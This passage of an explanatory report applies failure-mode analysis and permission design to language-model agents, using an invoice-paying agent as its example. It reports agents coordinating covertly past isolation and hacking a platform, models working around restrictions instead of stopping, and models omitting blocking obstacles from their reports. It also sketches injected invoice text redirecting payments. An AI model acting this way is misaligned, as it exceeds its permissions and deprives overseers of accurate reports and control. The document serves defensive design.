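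Research on workplace safety provides a better test, though it doesn't involve AI. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared California companies that the state picked at random for inspection with similar companies that it could have picked. The companies picked for inspection had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined California companies that adopted ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management. Those companies became more likely to report no injuries, but there was no evidence that their injury costs changed. The standard wasn't assigned at random, so this evidence is weaker, and ISO 9001 isn't mainly about safety. Even so, the results suggest that inspections backed by law improve safety more than a certified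 management system does.

The objection is therefore right about governance that ends with a completed form. The forklift's baseline is useful because without it nobody could tell which detector was running when a truck hit someone. The approval step is useful only if the safety manager sometimes refuses. A company can check this by submitting a detector it knows is bad, such as the one that misses people in rain capes, and seeing whether anyone stops it.

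Retirement is easy to neglect because it produces nothing new. When the company replaces the detector for good, it has to remove the old weights from every truck, including spares in storage, and check whether any other component was trained on the old detector's output. It should also archive a copy of the weights with the test records. If a worker later reports an injury from the previous winter, investigators will need to run the same weights on the same images.

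## Carrying out the same steps for systems of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a search function or a payment service, and choosing the next action after each result. Its functions are much less fixed than those of the forklift's detector, whose designers chose its one job before they trained it. The agent may choose its own subtasks as it runs, so engineers can't list all its functions in advance. One general model may also fill every role in the system, so components drawn as separate boxes on the diagram may share the same weights. The system's parts usually exchange ordinary sentences, which have no units and don't clearly separate information from instructions.

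Engineers can still divide a system of language-model agents into functions, analyse its failures and control its changes, but they have to impose more of the structure themselves because the model doesn't provide any.

### An invoice agent in five functions

Suppose the company that runs the warehouse wants an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent's top function is to pay each valid invoice once, in the right amount and to the right account. The harm is money sent to the wrong place, which the company may never recover. All the numbers for this agent are illustrative too.

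The quickest design would give one model the company's inbox and bank login and tell it to pay whatever is due. An FMEA of that design would have little more than one row, "pays wrongly", and no controls. The team divides the work instead:

| Function | Component | Output | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Language model | Supplier number, invoice number, amount in cents, currency, bank account and due date, or "cannot read" | Opens one invoice file |
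| Planning | Language model | Steps from a fixed list, such as "match to order" or "query supplier" | Proposes steps but runs none |
| Checking | Ordinary program, plus a second model that compares descriptions of goods | "Pass", "fail" or "cannot tell", with the records compared | Reads orders, delivery notes and the supplier register |
| Approval | A clerk for any new bank account or any amount over $5,000, otherwise a program | Approval of one amount to one account for one invoice | Reads the invoice and the checker's result |
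| Payment | Ordinary program | The bank's transaction number, or an error | Holds the only bank login, with a cap of $50,000 a day |

The outputs are typed interfaces, meaning each field has a fixed format and a permitted range, and a program rejects any message that doesn't fit. For example, if the reading model returns "about four thousand" as the amount, the program rejects the message. The program can't catch a wrong number in the right format, such as last month's balance, so the checker also compares the amount with the purchase order.

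Typed interfaces also limit the influence of text inside an invoice. Suppose an invoice contains the sentence "Our bank details have changed, please use the new account." The reading function passes on only an account number, and a clerk has to approve any number that isn't in the register. If the agents passed sentences to each other instead, the payment agent might treat this one as a message from another agent.

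The fixed list limits which subtasks the agent can choose. The planner may combine the steps in an order nobody foresaw, but the team has analysed each step. The team should also ask whether planning needs a model. Most invoices need the same few steps in the same order, so an ordinary program can process them and leave the planner only the exceptions, such as one invoice for two partial deliveries.

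The daily cap serves the same purpose as the forklift's speed limiter. It limits each day's loss to $50,000 no matter what the models do.

### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose each invoice takes 20 steps, a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the payment. If the mistakes are independent, the share of invoices that go through correctly is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one invoice in five goes wrong. Now suppose a checker examines every step and catches 90% of the mistakes, which are then corrected. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%:

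0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98

A checker that shares the model's blind spots might catch only half the mistakes:

0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90

The second checker lets through almost five times as many spoiled invoices as the first. The team therefore has to measure the catch rate on mistakes the model actually makes, because planted mistakes may be easier to spot. A second language model is a doubtful checker because even models from different companies share many errors, a problem that a program comparing two numbers doesn't have.

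Whether the steps themselves fail independently matters less. If no invoice had more than one mistake, 80% would go through, and if all the mistakes fell on the same 1% of invoices, 99% would. The 82% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case. For the forklift's two sensors, assuming independence gave a result close to the best case, because a collision required both to fail.

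Checkers also raise false alarms. One that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps raises about four for every ten invoices, and a clerk who sees that many will start dismissing them without reading them. A single check at the end that catches 90% of spoiled invoices would, in theory, also leave about 98% of invoices correct, with far fewer chances for a false alarm. That check has to come before the payment, because errors may be impossible to correct afterwards.

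### An FMEA of the invoice agent

With the functions and interfaces written down, the team can fill in the usual table. Part of it might look like this:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Control outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount in the right format | The reading model copies the previous balance | Company overpays | Program compares the amount with the order |
| Payment made twice | The bank replies late and the planner tries again | Supplier receives double | Payment program refuses a second payment for the same invoice |
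| Lost condition | The planner leaves out "hold until delivery" | Company pays for goods that never arrive | Approval requires a delivery note number |
| Endless repetition | The planner doesn't recognise that a supplier has answered | Supplier gets the same question 40 times | Limit of 30 steps per invoice |
| Unfinished check reported as done | A delivery note is missing | Clerk approves on false information | Program compares the files opened with the files required |

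The occurrence rating needs more care than it did for the frozen detector. Many agents' output is partly random, so an invoice that went through today may fail tomorrow. If the agent mishandles a particular invoice one time in ten, a single test will probably miss the problem. The team would have to run that invoice 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The rating therefore depends on both how often such invoices arrive and how often the agent gets them wrong.

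### What the failure studies counted

A team filling in the table can draw on the thousands of agent failures that researchers have collected, instead of relying on brainstorming. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,642 records of seven systems in which several agents work together on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts read about 150 of the records without a predefined list of failures and sorted what they found into 14 failure modes. Three of the experts then labelled small batches separately and refined the definitions until their agreement reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

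A language model labelled the full collection. When the researchers compared its labels with the experts', about one in six was wrong and the model had missed nearly a quarter of the failures, so the percentages below are approximate. About 44% of the labelled failures came from the design of the system, 32% from poor coordination between agents and 24% from missing or faulty checks. The most common single failure, at 15.7%, was repeating a completed step.

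Two of their cases could be added to the invoice agent's table. In one, an agent managing a phone app didn't tell its supervisor the required username format. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. A required field for the format would have prevented this. In the other, a team of agents wrote and reviewed a chess program, but the review checked things such as whether the code compiled, not whether the program followed the rules of chess.

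Cemri and colleagues also changed the design of one system, ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company. Giving the "chief executive" agent the final say raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and adding a check against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6, with the same underlying model. These results are encouraging for decomposition, but the test was small. If it used about 30 tasks, roughly the number of ChatDev records checked by hand, the 15.6-point gain amounts to about five more successful programs.

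The study's failure rates, from 41% to 86.7%, come from models of the GPT-4 generation and are weak evidence about current ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list of failure modes to newer models and found that incorrect checks were still common in failed runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, an incorrect check appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The corresponding figures for two other models were 83% and 43%, and 94% and 50%. The comparison doesn't prove that incorrect checks caused the failures, since harder tasks are also harder to check.

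Developers' bug reports give very different results. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) analysed by hand 385 faults sampled from 13,602 reports and fixes in 40 software repositories, and found 34 types. The most common root cause was data in a form that the receiving component wasn't designed to accept (28.0%), followed by changes in outside software that the agent depends on (21.9%). (The counts of causes add up to 361 faults, not 385, and the percentages are based on 361.) In one case, a program crashed because a function returned nothing when the next component needed a pair of values.

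Shah and colleagues conclude that designers should use strongly typed data between components and check it as soon as the model produces it. Their evidence supports this for the kind of fault they counted. But 234 of the 385 faults came from frameworks, the general-purpose code on which others build agents, and people report bugs there when code breaks, which doesn't happen when a model reads the wrong total from an invoice. Of the 145 developers they surveyed, 83.8% said the list of faults broadly matched their experience, but one pointed out that many failures are outputs that look correct but are logically wrong.

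*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compares 397 failures from research papers with 1,196 from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. On GitHub, 77.3% of the failures occurred while the agent was carrying out its steps, compared with 30.7% in the papers. Failures of an outside service or tool made up 26.3% on GitHub and 2.8% in the papers, and planning failures made up 0.7% and 8.1%.

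Li and colleagues warn that these figures don't measure how common a failure is in use. People report the failures they notice, and a crashed tool is easier to notice than a poor plan. An FMEA team can use all three studies to fill in the failure modes and causes, but shouldn't copy their percentages into the occurrence column.

For an FMEA, the most useful part of their scheme is its record of who or what was responsible for each failure. A failed payment call could mean that the agent supplied a wrong account number, that the bank's service was down, or that the bank sent a garbled reply which the agent accepted. Of 771 GitHub failures that occurred when agents acted on their surroundings during execution, 61% originated outside the agent. Retraining the agent or rewording its prompt would not have fixed most of those. The researchers examined 50 of the 771 and found 17 with a visible fix.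 Ten of the 17 originated outside the agent, and developers fixed all ten there, though ten is a small sample.

### Sorting an audit agent's findings by severity

Once an agent is running, its monitors may produce far more findings than anyone can read. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tried using FMEA severity levels to decide which findings a person should see. The method is the authors' own, and four of the five work at Reins AI, a vendor.

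They tested it on an agent that audits company accounts, which is similar to the invoice agent. The synthetic data covered 120 fictional manufacturers, each with ten documents such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. For 100 of them, the researchers also made a version with one planted error, such as a wrong total or a mismatched supplier, which gave 220 runs. The agent had two known defects. It treated every document as an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents received none.

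The monitors produced 10,453 findings. Sorting by severity sent 10,210 of them to automatic tracking and 243 to a person, a reduction of 98%. That reduction is less impressive because, according to the paper's footnote, 220 of the 243 came from a monitor that counted hidden files created by the test computer's operating system and mistakenly reported missing documents. The researchers don't show that any of the other 23 led to a useful repair.

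The severity level also depended entirely on which monitor produced the finding, so the sorting mostly reproduced decisions the researchers had made beforehand. One of those decisions looks wrong. The agent treated every document as an invoice, which helped make it useless as an auditor, yet the 10,057 findings this defect generated were all rated "marginal" and sent to tracking that no person reviews. Rating each finding separately missed the severity of their shared cause. Grouping the findings by cause first would have put this defect at the top of the list as a single item.

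The monitors' findings on bundles with a planted error were indistinguishable from those on clean bundles, which contradicted the researchers' hypothesis. Boston and colleagues explain that the agent's own defects obscured everything else. They recommend monitoring early to find such defects, and expect error detection to become possible once developers have repaired them. That may be true, but they haven't tested it, so the experiment provides no evidence that the method can detect a wrong payment.

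One of the defects was that the comparing component reported "pass" every time, even though it had nothing to compare. A better interface would have exposed this on the first run by letting the component report that it could not make the comparison. The invoice checker's "cannot tell" and the forklift detector's "cannot see" serve the same purpose.

### Failures that arise between agents

An FMEA of each function can miss what happens when several agents influence each other. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote a guide to such failures for organisations that control all the agents involved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the observation that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They describe six failure modes, which might look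 like this in the invoice system:

| Failure mode | Invoice example |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | The reading model gets the currency wrong, and every later step uses it |
| Communication failure | The planner and the checker keep asking each other for the same document |
| Monoculture collapse | The reading and checking models, built on the same base, misread the same layout |
| Conformity bias | The checker drops a correct objection because the other agents disagree |
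| Deficient theory of mind | The planner assumes the checker knows that the goods arrived damaged |
| Mixed motives | One agent has the goal of paying late to save cash, another of paying early to earn discounts |

Case studies in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provide some evidence for the first and fourth of these. A chain of agents gave a confident probability because later stages never checked whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. When agents instead criticised each other's answers, the group abandoned a correct minority view.

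To estimate how likely each failure is, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulation and allowing more potential harm at each stage, and combining several kinds of evidence. They put most weight on validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is meant to. The invoice agent might do very well on simulated invoices because the simulator gives every supplier the same layout. If it also does well on last year's real invoices, with a dummy bank in place of the real one, the team has more reason to trust the result.

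The guide is a good source of questions, but it leaves out much of what an FMEA needs. It doesn't rate severity or propose treatments, on the grounds that both depend on the organisation. That is reasonable for a general guide, but a team that stopped there wouldn't know which of its six concerns to address first.

The assumption that one organisation controls every agent is also hard to maintain, because the supplier may have its own agent with instructions to get paid as soon as possible. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and hold private information, and finds failure modes that don't arise when agents share a workspace. An act that serves one party faithfully can be a failure for the other. If the invoice agent tells the supplier's agent how much the company could afford to pay today, no function has malfunctioned in the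 ordinary sense, so the table needs a separate row for disclosure. The "query supplier" step should also send only fixed forms.

Reid and colleagues also focus on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones, because in July 2025 they thought most risks to organisations came from models that weren't capable enough. They advised readers to watch for deception as models improved, and events in 2026 made that advice look more urgent.

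### Isolation, permissions and reports after the incidents of 2026

In one incident, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other.

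Many safety calculations assume that agents are isolated from one another. When three agents separately check an invoice and all approve it, their agreement is much weaker evidence if they could read each other's notes. The team should list every place where one agent can write and another can read, including shared folders, logs and caches, and treat each as an interface. It should also test the isolation, for example by putting a harmless marker in one agent's workspace and searching for it in the other agents' workspaces.

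Permissions were the weak point in a set of incidents at Anthropic. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which the company published in October 2026, reported that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

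An instruction in a prompt that forbids an action is a request the model may not follow, so it shouldn't appear in the FMEA's controls column. The invoice planner can't pay anyone, whatever it tries, because it has no bank login. When the payment program refuses a request, it should stop work on that invoice and alert a person rather than let the planner try another way to get it paid. The incidents happened partly during testing, so a test version of the agent needs the same limits as the real one and must never hold a working bank login.

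Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Craft to Constitution*, had proposed building agents around this separation. An ordinary program, called a governor, applies written rules to the model's actions before they are carried out. They object that on the main commercial platforms, each developer has to remember to put the safety checks in the right places. A governor that checks every action would remove that source of error. Like the forklift's action checker, though, it can enforce only rules that somebody can write, so it could require an approval for every payment but couldn't forbid payments for misleading invoices. The work is a perspective paper that argues for the design and doesn't measure how much safer it is.

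Detectability is harder to ensure, because the easiest way to find out what an agent did is to read its own report, which can omit problems. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two of its tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced the omissions.

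In FMEA terms, an agent's report can't be the detection control for that agent's failures. If a delivery note is missing and the summary for the clerk doesn't mention it, the clerk will approve the payment without knowing. The control in the table compares the file system's record of the files the agent opened with the files the check requires. A required field for "steps not completed" would also help, because an empty field is easier to notice than a missing sentence. But it can't replace the comparison, because the agent fills it in.

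The team also cannot count on an error message. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal. Language models that judged the same failures afterwards sometimes disagreed about the cause. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish an account that merely rationalises an outcome from an explanation that someone can test. The clerk can test the evidence in the file log.

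### Guarantees in three layers

Some researchers want stronger assurance than a table of controls can give. In an assume-guarantee contract, a component guarantees a property of its output if its input meets a stated assumption. For example, the invoice checker might guarantee that the amount matches the order, assuming the reading function passed on the right order number. If each component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption, engineers can reason about the whole chain from its parts.

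Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three such contracts for an agent, each holding with some probability. Their example is a care robot that must visit three residents and bring water if needed. The user layer compares the plan with the instructions and the home's policies before the robot observes anything. The operational layer checks that current conditions are within the robot's operational design domain, and blocks a visit to one room because of a medical procedure. The functional layer controls the movements and stops the robot when somebody steps into the corridor.

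The invoice agent could have similar layers. One would check that the plan is authorised, another that the supplier register is up to date and the bank's service is working, and the last that each payment stays within its limits.

If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the three guarantees hold, then whether or not the layers fail independently:

P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

With probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, the agent is safe in at least 96% of runs. Engineers can get an exact figure by multiplying conditional probabilities:

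P(all three hold) = p₁ × P(2 holds, given 1) × P(3 holds, given 1 and 2)

One of the paper's other formulas is wrong as printed. It starts with the simple bound and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, and the paper presents the result as another lower bound. Suppose the same model runs all three layers and makes them all fail together in 1% of runs, with no other failures. Each guarantee holds with probability 0.99, and each of the three pairs fails together with probability 0.01. The formula gives 2.97 − 2 + 0.03 = 1, so the agent would appear perfectly safe even though it fails in 1% of runs. Subtracting the smallest of the three pair probabilities corrects the formula.

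This matters because we should expect a shared model in these systems. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that such failures make their bounds too cautious rather than invalid. That is true of the simple bound, but not of the faulty formula or of a design that relies on one layer to catch what another let through.

Their central claim is that at least three layers are needed, because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. This is partly a matter of definition, since they would say that a single program running three checks at three different times contains three layers. The advice behind the claim is still sound, because a team can't know before the agent starts whether the bank's service will be working an hour later.

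An agent also receives information as it works, rather than in three separate batches. For example, the invoice planner may receive a supplier's reply at step 12 and change its plan. The contracts then hold only if the new plan goes through all the checks again, including the first.

The probabilities are also hard to estimate because each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so 1,000 steps from 50 invoices aren't 1,000 independent trials. Bensalem and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with conditions that drift after approval. Their framework also covers only a single agent. For several agents, they suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to a person with the authority to give it. That layer would have rejected many of the instructions on the agents' message board. For now, the framework is more useful for deciding where to put checks than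 for certifying a probability.

### Changing a model, a prompt or a tool

The invoice agent can change in more ways than the forklift's detector, and some of the changes look trivial. Xu and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that edits a prompt to make an agent sound more professional and finds that the agent now misclassifies customers' requests. Even a one-word edit to a prompt therefore needs the same approval as new model weights, and the baseline has to include the prompts, the tool descriptions, the list of permitted steps and every permission, as well as the exact version of the model.

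Changes that other people make can also affect the system. Shah and colleagues found 28 cases in which an agent's software failed to install, and 26 of them came from a change in something the software depended on. A team can prevent many of these failures by specifying the exact version of every code library. It has less control over a model that runs on a supplier's computers. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the contracts can stay the same when the model changes, but the team must re-estimate all their probabilities.

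The team needs a fixed set of test invoices with known answers, which Xu and colleagues call a golden dataset. If a new version processes about 150 different invoices without a mistake, the team can be 95% confident that it mishandles no more than one invoice in 50. The test should also include requests that the payment program must refuse, such as a second payment for the same invoice, because an edit to a tool can accidentally remove a limit.

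The team may be unable to go back to the old version if the supplier has withdrawn the old model. Before it needs to go back, the team should check whether it can, and either test a second model or make sure that enough clerks still know how to pay an invoice by hand.
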